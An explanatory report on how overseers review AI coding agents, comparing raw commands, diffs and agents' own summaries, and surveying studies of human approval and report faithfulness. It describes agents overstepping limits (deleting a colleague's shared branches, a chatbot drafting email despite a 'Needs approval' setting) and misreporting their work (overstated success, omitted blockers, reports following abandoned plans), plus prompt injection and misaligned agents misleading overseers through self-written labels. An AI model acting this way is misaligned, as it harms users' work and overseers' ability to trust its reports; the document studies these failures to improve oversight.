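# Should overseers of AI agents review raw actions or the agent's own summaries?

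## What can an overseer of an AI agent look at?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files or operating a web browser. It keeps working until it finishes its task or someone stops it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known agents that write software. An agent's overseer is the person who may stop it, correct it or accept its work, though a second model sometimes fills this role.

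The overseer can read the agent's raw actions, meaning the exact commands, file changes and other tool calls that the computer executes, or what the agent writes about them. The agent's account is shorter and in plain English, but it comes from the agent being reviewed.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one used by OpenAI's Codex. The software around the model sends it the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The model only produces text, so the software has to run the command. It then adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which can output another tool call. The turn ends when the model writes a message with no tool call. GitHub's *The agent loop*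 describes much the same cycle for its Copilot agent.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an example session that starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads two files, edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then reports, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." That line summarizes five tool calls, which a programmer could check in a minute or two. Bigger jobs take dozens of calls, and Bolin says a single turn could include hundreds.

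### The records a session leaves

Programmers usually keep their code in Git, a system that stores every version of a project. A branch is a separate line of work that someone may later merge into the main version. Each programmer has branches on their own machine, and a team keeps shared ones on a server.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, includes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic gives just this outline, so the command, names and messages below are illustrative.

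The agent may begin by stating a plan to list the branches, pick out the stale ones and delete them. It writes the plan itself, either as ordinary prose or through a planning tool like the one in Codex. Its later commands don't have to follow the plan, and this plan doesn't define "stale" or specify whose branches could be deleted.

Many models also generate reasoning, which is text that works through the problem before the answer. Overseers rarely see the original text and usually read another model's summary of it. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the readable version is always a summary written by a different model, and current Claude models leave it out unless the developer asks for it. Codex likewise receives a summary and an encrypted copy of the reasoning.

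The action log is the list of tool calls and their results. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) distinguishes the log from the agent's plan and report by who writes them. The agent writes the plan and report, while the surrounding software records the log as the calls happen. In the branch case, the log would contain the listing, the delete command and the server's reply, with a line for every branch removed. The agent still has some influence over the log, because it chose the commands and wrote any comments inside them. Tool results can also contain text written by outsiders, such as the contents of a web page.

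A diff shows, line by line, what a change adds to and removes from a file. An ordinary program, not the agent, compares the two versions to produce it. A diff would show the change made by a bug fix, but it would be empty for the branch deletion, since removing a branch from a server alters no file in the project.

The self-report is the agent's message at the end, "I've cleaned up four old branches." Another model, or a simple program, could instead write an independent summary from the log. It might state that the agent deleted four branches from the shared server, chose them by name and never checked their age. This summary can only include what is in the log, so if the agent never looked up who had last worked on each branch, that information will be missing.

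### One deletion, four displays

Suppose the software stops the agent just before the delete, at an approval gate, where an action waits until an overseer allows it. The command might look like this:

```
git branch -r | grep 'origin/feature-' | sed 's|origin/||' | xargs git push origin --delete
```

The command lists the server's branches, selects those whose names start with "feature-" and passes them to a delete instruction. A reader who knows Git can tell from the last few words that the deletion happens on the server, and can also see that nothing in the command checks how old a branch is. The names of the branches to be deleted do not appear in the command, and a reader who does not know Git will learn very little from it.

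The agent may also write a one-line label that appears next to the command, such as "Delete old feature branches that are no longer needed." In Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a request to run a shell command has separate fields for the command and its description. The sample program prints both before asking for a yes or no, but doesn't check that they agree. The tool definition in docs.rs' *claude-agent 0.2.25*, an open-source library for building agents, calls for a description of five to ten words. The label about the branches presents two of the agent's judgements, "old" and "no longer needed", as if they were facts, and it doesn't mention the server. The label has no effect on what the computer runs, and Anthropic removes such descriptions before passing requests to its own automatic checker.

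A program could also ask the server what the command would remove:

| Branch | Last change | Made by | Merged into the main version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| feature-login | 14 months ago | the user | yes |
| feature-search | 8 months ago | the user | yes |
| feature-export | 3 weeks ago | a colleague | no |
| feature-billing | yesterday | a colleague | no |

Someone who has never used Git can see the problem here. Two of the four branches hold a colleague's unmerged work, and one of them is a day old. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), a guide from Amazon's cloud business, takes this approach in a sample request to delete three databases. The dialog names them and warns that live services still depend on two of them. The usefulness of such a list depends on which columns its designer chose. Without the last two columns of this table, a reviewer would see only four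 plausible branch names and some dates.

A second model, given the user's request and the command, might write: "Deletes every branch on the shared server whose name starts with 'feature-', without checking age or whether the work has been merged." The overseer can see from this description that the command isn't limited to "old branches", which neither the command nor the label makes plain. The second model can't identify the colleague's branches unless it also receives the list, and the overseer has to rely on it having read the command correctly.

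### How raw is raw?

An overseer can't always tell from a command what it will do. In another Cloudscape example, the agent asks to run `npm test`, above a note to the user that no files will change and nothing will be published. But the command could do either, because it runs whatever script the project's configuration file lists under the name "test". An agent that can edit that file can change what the command does. Similarly, an overseer can't tell what a script does from the name `cleanup.sh`, and the agent may have written that script ten steps earlier.

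Anthropic instructs its automatic checker to judge an action by its real-world effect rather than by the text of the command. The checker treats several commands joined together as one action, and if the agent writes a script and runs it, the checker has to assess the script's contents. A human overseer who wants the same assurance has to open the script or scroll back to where the agent created it.

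Even the full text of a script doesn't show its targets if a pattern selects them when the script runs, as with the branches. The script can also affect more than its targets. On GitHub, for example, deleting a branch also closes any open proposal to merge it. So "reviewing the raw action" can mean glancing at one line or spending fifteen minutes tracing what that line will do, and a reviewer who only glances has checked much less than the phrase suggests.

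### Before or after, reversible or not

An overseer at an approval gate can still prevent the action. The gate does not rely on the agent's cooperation because, as Anthropic notes for Claude Code, the software rather than the model enforces permission rules. In a later review, the overseer reads the log, the diff or the self-report once the work is done, which interrupts nobody and lets the overseer judge the result as a whole.

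Claude Code lets users review both actions and written plans, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. In manual mode, the agent asks for approval before most edits, shell commands and network connections. Another mode allows file edits without asking, for users who prefer to review the diff later. In plan mode, the agent usually cannot edit the project until the user has approved a written plan. Approving a plan is a weaker check than approving an action, because a user who agrees to "delete the stale branches" has not yet seen which branches will be deleted.

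Whether an overseer can safely wait to review an action until afterwards depends mostly on whether anyone can undo it. If an agent spoils a file in Git, one command restores the old version, but nobody can recall a sent email. A deleted branch falls in between. Anthropic classes the deletion as irreversible, and it is for a team with no other copy, but a colleague who still has the branch on a laptop can restore it. The command is the same in both cases, so an overseer can't tell from the command alone whether the deletion can be undone.

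Commands that plainly destroy something seem to be rare. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied 5,851 sessions, containing 355,942 tool calls, in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. About one call in 310 matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents or overwriting a project's shared history. The count is rough, because deleting a folder of temporary files would match, and the patterns they mention do not include removing a branch from a server. Still, it suggests that an overseer could focus on a small fraction of an agent's actions, provided something picks out the right ones.

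### Four ways to go wrong, and what the report would look like

Anthropic's March 2026 account gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and misalignment. It does not discuss how each would affect the agent's own summary, but much of that follows from the definitions.

An overeager agent understands what the user wants but goes further than the user would allow. For example, it might use a password it found or delete something that was in its way. Its report may well be accurate. If it writes "I deleted four old branches from the server", only the word "old" is false, and the user learns what happened, although too late to stop it. The agent is unlikely to flag the deletion as a problem, because it treated it as part of the job.

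An honest mistake, by contrast, carries over into the agent's report. An agent may mistake a shared resource for a private one, or someone else's branch for its own, and then describe its action in those terms. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If it had succeeded, it would presumably have reported that it had cancelled the user's job, and a more candid agent would have reported the same thing. The log would at least contain the name of the job.

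Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in something the agent reads, such as a file or a web page, to redirect it. The model writes its closing message from the same conversation that contains the planted text, so an attacker who can make the agent send out a password file can also try to make it leave that step out of the message.

A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own, would have a reason to mislead its overseer. It could most obviously do so in the self-report and the one-line label, since it writes both. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see misaligned agents in practice at the time.

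Mistakes, injection and misalignment all turn the agent into a compromised reporter, a source whose reports are wrong in ways that matter. An overseer who sees only the report cannot tell whether any of these problems is present, or which one. The cause matters less to an overseer who sees the action itself, and Anthropic's answer is to block the action whatever the cause.

### What commercial agents showed their users in mid-2026

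Products differ widely in how much of this they show people. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, then tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. The proposals mostly aimed to spare users effort, state the rules formally and enforce them with predictable code instead of a model's judgement. None of the 21 fully achieved all three goals, and only three systems relied on asking the user to decide as the agent worked.

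The commercial agents relied heavily on asking the user for approval. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to grant it in advance. But ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex had a setting, off by default, that let a model review actions in the user's place. Once turned on, it applied to every tool in the session.

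The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even when the setting labelled "Needs approval" was on. Michael and Roesner found the evidence in the browser's technical log, where the request was tagged as requiring no approval. When they asked Claude why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An ordinary user, who does not keep that log open, would have seen no sign that the request had bypassed approval.

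The study covered only five products from two companies, and the researchers could not examine the internal workings of any of them. The products have also changed since. According to Anthropic's current documentation, new interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal start by default in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions and the user sees few prompts. Many users of that product now mostly have the agent's self-report and the diff to look at.

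### Too much to read, or a report no one can trust

An overseer who insists on reading raw actions soon has more material than they can read attentively in the time available. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich collected, the agent made about 65 tool calls on average, excluding sessions in which it took no action, and a single call can contain a long script. People with that much to review may keep approving actions without reading them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts.

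The self-report spares the overseer from reading a long record of actions. But the model that chose the actions also chooses what to report. If it mistook a colleague's branch for an old one and deleted it, the user will read that it deleted an old branch.

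## Do people catch dangerous actions when shown the raw command?

An overseer who reads raw commands doesn't have to trust the agent's account, but must notice when a command is dangerous. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 people each saw one dangerous command among ordinary ones, and most of them approved it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which the company hired testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

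The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed. The other two numbers in this table follow from the totals:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
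| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the check, 943 would have been stopped, only six more than the check alone stopped.

Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random. If it didn't, the people who clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier than the rest. Either way, fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, since about 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early.

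### What was on the screen?

A Claude Code permission prompt normally shows the agent's description of a command along with the command itself. The example in Anthropic's documentation shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can answer yes or no, or choose a form of yes that reduces future prompts.

Anthropic doesn't say what description, if any, appeared with the dangerous commands. If the original description stayed in place, a tester might have seen a command that wipes a database under the label "Run the test suite", and the result would partly measure trust in the label. If the researchers wrote a new description that matched the command, testers approved actions whose danger they could have read in plain English, which would look worse for human review. The 13.6% therefore measures how people respond to a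 permission prompt, which may not be the same as how well they read a raw command. The automatic check never sees these descriptions, so they couldn't have misled it.

No group of testers saw a summary instead of the command, so the study can't tell us whether a summary would have helped.

### Would people be more careful with their own projects?

People probably catch at least some dangerous actions when shown the raw command, though this may depend on the setting. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, and 107 of them answered questions about permission prompts. About 82% said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A tester who approved a destructive command in a study environment might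 therefore have refused it on an employer's servers. However, the testers knew that someone was judging their work, which should have made them more attentive.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making its automatic check the default. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so some of the 143 refusals may have had nothing to do with danger. In ordinary use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's prompts. At that rate, about 32 of the 1,053 testers would have refused even a harmless command. The 5% refusal rate late in long sessions is barely above that 3%.

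Evidence from real projects supports the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. However, users may have picked different modes for different kinds of work, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

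Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, found the result about people easy to believe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

The 13.6% is not a reliable estimate for an engineer about to change a live database. Anthropic wrote in March that its check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who already approved every action carefully, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But to match the check's result in the study, people facing real stakes would have to catch dangerous actions more than six times as often as the participants did.

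### Why users approve 97% of prompts and reject 39% of plans

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March. It suggests that many users click by reflex. They may, but the approval rate doesn't prove it, because if only one prompt in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. Only about one tool call in 310 looked irreversible in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data. The share among prompts should be higher, because harmless reads usually don't trigger a prompt, but it could still be well under 3%. On ordinary work, Anthropic's automatic check is even more permissive than its users. In an internal test on 10,000 real tool calls, it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. Telling a careful reviewer from a careless one requires planting an action that the reviewer should refuse, as Anthropic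 did in its study.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they read plans more closely. Two small studies support this. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) reports on four software engineers who used an agent called Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. All four concentrated hardest at the planning stage, and three went back to read the conversation closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. Many put a lot of work into the plan because they would rather fix a design than change finished code.

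A plan is also easier to review. It usually arrives once per task, is written in ordinary English, and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. Nobody in these studies planted a dangerous step in a plan to test whether people would catch it.

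Checking the plan carefully can also make people less careful later. Several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues judged the finished work by the quality of the plan, assuming the agent had followed it. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." Reviewers who work this way would miss an agent's departure from a good plan.

### Not reading

Some people approve a dangerous command because they never read it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to go faster.

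About 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. They were describing their own habits, though, and may have overstated how careful they are. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

The engineers in the Excel study stopped paying attention once the agent began producing code. Two looked around the room while it worked, and a third said, "I'm not reading all of that." They mostly judged the work by whether the Excel file came out right. Afterwards, none of the four could say how many functions the script contained, though even a good reviewer has no particular reason to count them. Only two understood what the first function did. Most of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 also rarely watched their agents work. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks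 that finished quickly.

People respond less to something that keeps recurring, which psychologists call *habituation*. Security researchers encountered this problem long before AI agents existed. As Salerno and colleagues recount, studies of Android phones found that people paid limited attention to permission requests and had a limited understanding of them. Other research found that repeated exposure to security warnings can reduce attention, and that the way a browser warning is presented affects how people respond. An agent's prompts are harder to judge than a phone's because a phone app asks for something fixed, such as access to the camera, while an agent may ask to run a command it has just composed. The user then has to judge both what the command does and whether it fits the task.

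Overseers habituate more when dangerous commands are rare. At the rates that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found, an overseer would see an irreversible-looking command roughly once every five sessions, and many of those would be harmless. The rest of the time, skipping the reading saves time and does no harm, so the overseer keeps learning that it's safe. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less its operator practises the work or keeps track of what is happening, so the operator is least prepared when the machine needs correcting. This is a position paper and doesn't report an experiment, but the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is the kind of decline Mitchell and colleagues would expect.

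Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either switched off permission checks entirely or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Not understanding

Other people read the command but can't tell what it does. On the forum of Cursor, another coding tool, one user asked for an "Explain" button beside the approval options, in a post titled *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*. The agent often proposed several chained commands, or tools the user didn't work with every day. The user then had to stop, look up each part elsewhere and guess whether the whole chain matched what they had intended. Someone in a hurry probably won't look up the parts.

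Professional experience doesn't solve this, because agents let people work in areas they don't know. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had released a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted to being no judge of Go. Another said that when the agent used an unfamiliar code library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Neither knew the language or library well enough for more reading time to help much.

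People do better when they can understand what they are approving, at least in short sessions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. In one group, 34 participants each approved or denied 18 actions described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The group blocked 59.6% of those seven and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

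Participants' success varied by action. Only 7 of the 34 let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling, but 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet and 30 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight. These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, partly because most of the unwanted actions were mild. Participants also had little chance to get used to saying yes, since there were only 18 prompts and more than a third deserved a refusal. Yan wrote the descriptions, so participants never had to wonder whether the agent was misdescribing its own action. The result is still evidence against the idea that people will approve anything. They can exercise judgement when prompts are few, clear and often deserve a refusal, though Yan's study can't separate the effects of those three conditions.

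### Not knowing what to check

A reviewer can also understand what they are shown and still miss the problem because they check the wrong thing. In the branch deletion described earlier, a user who understood the whole command might not think to check who had last worked on each branch.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 36 programmers, who reviewed finished code rather than commands awaiting approval. Each used an agent to complete six short Python tasks. On two of them, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but still passed the task's automatic tests. The instructions warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

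Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's approval is therefore very weak evidence that the work is correct.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A programmer who entered a charge and an equal refund would see the error at once, because the balance should have been zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got towards a revealing test like this one. The 43 failures break down as follows:

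| How the review failed | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

Only six of the failures came from doing no extra checking. In 28 others the programmer checked further, but in ways that didn't expose the defect. Several of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed would have been vulnerable to the same mistake, since they treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

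Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants averaged nearly 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and under 6 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and found no pattern that reliably separated successful reviews from failed ones. Software that tracked where users looked might show that they had looked at a command, but not whether they had checked the right thing.

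An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, a single success removes most of the added alertness, and overseers of real agents see long runs of successes.

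The effect of feedback appeared to last longer. After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checking on about nine tasks in ten both before and after the feedback, but afterwards they more often recognised the defect when their checks revealed it.

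## How much do agents' own reports leave out or get wrong?

In the branch example, the agent reported, "I've cleaned up four old branches." It didn't mention the shared server. This is an omission, something the agent did or found but left out of its report. The agent also called the branches old without checking their age. This is an unfaithful claim, a statement that the log contradicts or doesn't support.

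Omissions and unfaithful claims need different remedies. An overseer can catch an unfaithful claim by comparing it with the log, but checking every sentence of a report this way may not reveal what the report omits. A longer report may include what a short one omits, but it also gives a mistaken agent more chances to make false claims.

### Nine actions in ten go unmentioned

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the agent's final message with the log in 5,115 coding sessions. A model split each message into separate claims, such as "I updated the config file." Simple rules then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and a model handled the claims that the rules couldn't place. The omission score is the share of actions that no claim matched:

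omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

The mean was 0.906, so a report referred to roughly one action in eleven.

The study's median omission rate of 95% sounds worse than it is. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Since each claim can match only one action, such a report would omit at least 93% of the actions however good it was. If an agent wrote "I changed the date format in all twelve files," the study would count one edit as reported and eleven as omitted. Many of the missing actions are also file reads and searches that no overseer wants to hear about.

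The same study measured recoverability, or how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A model read each report and listed the actions it implied, using six broad types such as reading, writing and running commands. The researchers scored the list against the log from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missing and invented actions. The mean was 0.20 and the median 0.14. Length also explains much of these low scores. A reader who correctly inferred four actions out of 59, and added nothing false, would score only 0.13. The researchers also told the model not to fill in steps that a competent agent would probably have taken, although a human reader would fill them in without thinking.

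Both figures therefore mostly show that reports are short. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed some of the agent's code than in other sessions. A report that omits a lot is normal, so it gives an overseer almost no warning that something went wrong.

### Reports that follow the plan instead of the work

In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a stated plan with the log, agents dropped about 28% of their planned steps on average. The researchers wanted to know whether the final reports described what the agents had planned or what they had done.

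They turned the plan, log and report into sequences of action types. They then calculated the share of the report's sequence that appeared in the same order in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared in the same order in the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It does only the first two but reports all three. The plan contains all of the reported steps and the log contains two-thirds of them, so the score is +1/3. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

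Across 2,327 sessions the median score was zero, so reports didn't generally resemble the agent's plan more than its actions. But the score rose as agents strayed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. When agents strayed furthest, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the actions.

Part of that correlation is built into the method. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log, so the score can't be positive. But the score doesn't have to be positive when the agent abandons the plan, so the drift in those sessions is probably real. The measure is still coarse, because the typical report contains only four claims and "running a command" covers many different things.

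The drift matters most to people who check the plan carefully and then stop watching, as several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues did. If the agent abandons the plan, its report may still match what they approved.

### What can a reader learn from a report?

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested with questions whether a reader knows what they need to know, which counting actions can't show. Its method, CTXGAP, used 37 tasks in which an agent had to fix a real problem in an open-source Python project. The agent received four instructions in turn: investigate, make the fix, run tests and report the result, and assess the remaining risk.

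After each stage, a model extracted facts from the full record of the work, such as a failed attempt, a decision or an unresolved risk, and turned them into questions. This produced 4,799 usable questions. A model then answered the same questions from different material, and a separate judging step gave full, half or no credit:

| What the reader had | Score |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and all the agent's reports so far | 52.0% |
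| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including tool results and the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The terminal record was about four times as long as the reports. Reading it recovered roughly half of what the reports had lost, but the terminal doesn't display everything the agent sees. The reader was a model that took in the whole text, and a person scrolling through 25,000 characters of output would probably do worse. The agents themselves scored 93.6% on the same questions, so they still had the information that their reports left out.

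The gap remained even when the agent succeeded. At the end of the 30 tasks in which hidden tests confirmed the fix, readers of the reports scored 57.1% and readers of the full record scored 91.9%, even though the agent had just been asked to assess the remaining risk.

Some of the missing information was important. One agent working on Django, a widely used framework for building websites, found a problem affecting sites with certain kinds of custom user accounts. If someone changed their password and then visited the site from another device, the site could return a server error instead of logging them out. The agent didn't convey this in its reports, so a supervisor relying on them couldn't have decided whether the risk was acceptable.

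Other questions asked about details that few supervisors would need. In another Django task, the agent wrote two test scripts, and its report mentioned a test with a fake database program but not the scripts' names or how they differed. The reader of the reports failed the question about the scripts. Such questions count towards the 41-point gap just as the question about the server error does.

Xu and colleagues tried to separate important questions from trivial ones by having two models judge whether each of 200 sampled questions was relevant to a supervisor's decisions. On the 125 that both models considered relevant, the scores were 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the full record, a gap nearly as wide as the one across all questions. No human supervisor judged the questions, though, and one of the models considered about three-quarters of them relevant, which suggests its standard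 was generous.

They also tested whether missing facts would change what a supervisor did. A model playing the supervisor read the reports plus one extra fact and wrote the next instruction. Adding a fact missing from the reports changed the instruction 19 percentage points more often than adding a fact the supervisor already had. The evidence that the new instruction used the added fact was weaker.

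### Would better-written reports close the gap?

The agent had often mentioned the relevant event, but too vaguely to be useful. For example, an agent might write "I tested the database connection" without saying which connection, under what conditions, or what happened. Two people examined 195 of the facts that readers couldn't recover. They estimated that 55% to 59% of the gap came from facts that the report mentioned without enough detail to answer the question. Adding a bare mention of a fact to the report made no measurable difference. Adding the supporting evidence raised scores by 19 points compared with a bare mention, although the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose that evidence.

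Agents could write more informative reports without making them longer. At 129 of the checkpoints, Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports from the full record while keeping the total length about the same. Readers' scores rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Only the gain of about eight points is informative, because the starting score differs from the 52.0% in the main test. A second version, aimed at the kinds of information that reports tend to lose, scored 75.7%, no measurable improvement over the first.

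An eight-point gain is useful, but much of the gap remains, and closing more of it takes extra text. In a separate test, the researchers added a summary to the original reports. An ordinary summary raised the score only from 51.2% to 51.8%. A summary written to cover specific kinds of information reached 68.6% on a slightly smaller set of checkpoints, but it typically added about 5,700 characters, or roughly two pages. Overseers who want fuller reports will have to specify what the reports should cover and spend more time reading them.

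### When the agent doesn't mention what blocked it

An agent's report can leave out fifty file searches without harm, but an overseer needs to know if the agent couldn't do part of the job. OpenAI tested for this before releasing two new models in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

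A model can behave better while it works and still report less candidly afterwards, so an overseer can't assume that a new version's reports have improved along with its conduct.

OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions in Codex. This fits the CTXGAP result that agents could answer questions about things they hadn't reported. The reduction also means that a report's quality depends on the software around the model as well as the model itself. A company that runs the same model in its own software would have to write and test similar instructions.

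### More than a third of reports contained an unfaithful claim

Fuller reports don't help if they are wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports, each from a different randomly selected session, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). Of those, 62 had exactly one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

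One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. They marked a claim as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or if it went identifiably beyond what the records established. An agent's failure to run a test was not enough by itself. The researchers didn't count claims as unfaithful when missing evidence left them unsettled, so the true share of unfaithful claims could be higher.

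Judging from the accuracy figures Yang and colleagues give for their automatic detector, about one in five of the claims they could settle was unfaithful. Because a report contains several claims, an overseer who spot-checks only one would usually find nothing wrong, even in a report that contains a false claim.

To learn what kinds of mistakes agents make, the researchers examined a separate sample of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. They sorted these claims into four categories, and a few fit more than one. Several of the cases involve a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project.

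| Category | Share of claims | What the agent reported | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place" for a task to add dropdown menus | Other controls on the same page still used text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14 | It had grown to 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An audio function was the cause of complete silence | Nothing had singled out that function as the cause |
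| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A fix was "already on that PR" | Someone had merged the pull request over an hour before the fix existed |

The 69.3% may not apply to unfaithful claims in general. Users tend to discover overstated success because they try the feature and it fails. They are less likely to discover that the agent gave the wrong reason for a failure, especially if its next attempt happens to work.

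Most of these claims accompanied real work. In one session the agent rebuilt a plugin for OpenCode, another coding tool, and ran a startup test that passed in 19 milliseconds. It reported that the plugin should start normally. But the test had used a stand-in for OpenCode's services, and the plugin hung when the user tried it. A reviewer who checked only that the test had run and passed would have missed the agent's mistake, which was to infer from the test that the plugin would start in OpenCode. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent could have reported the passing test, mentioned the stand-in and added that startup in OpenCode still needed checking.

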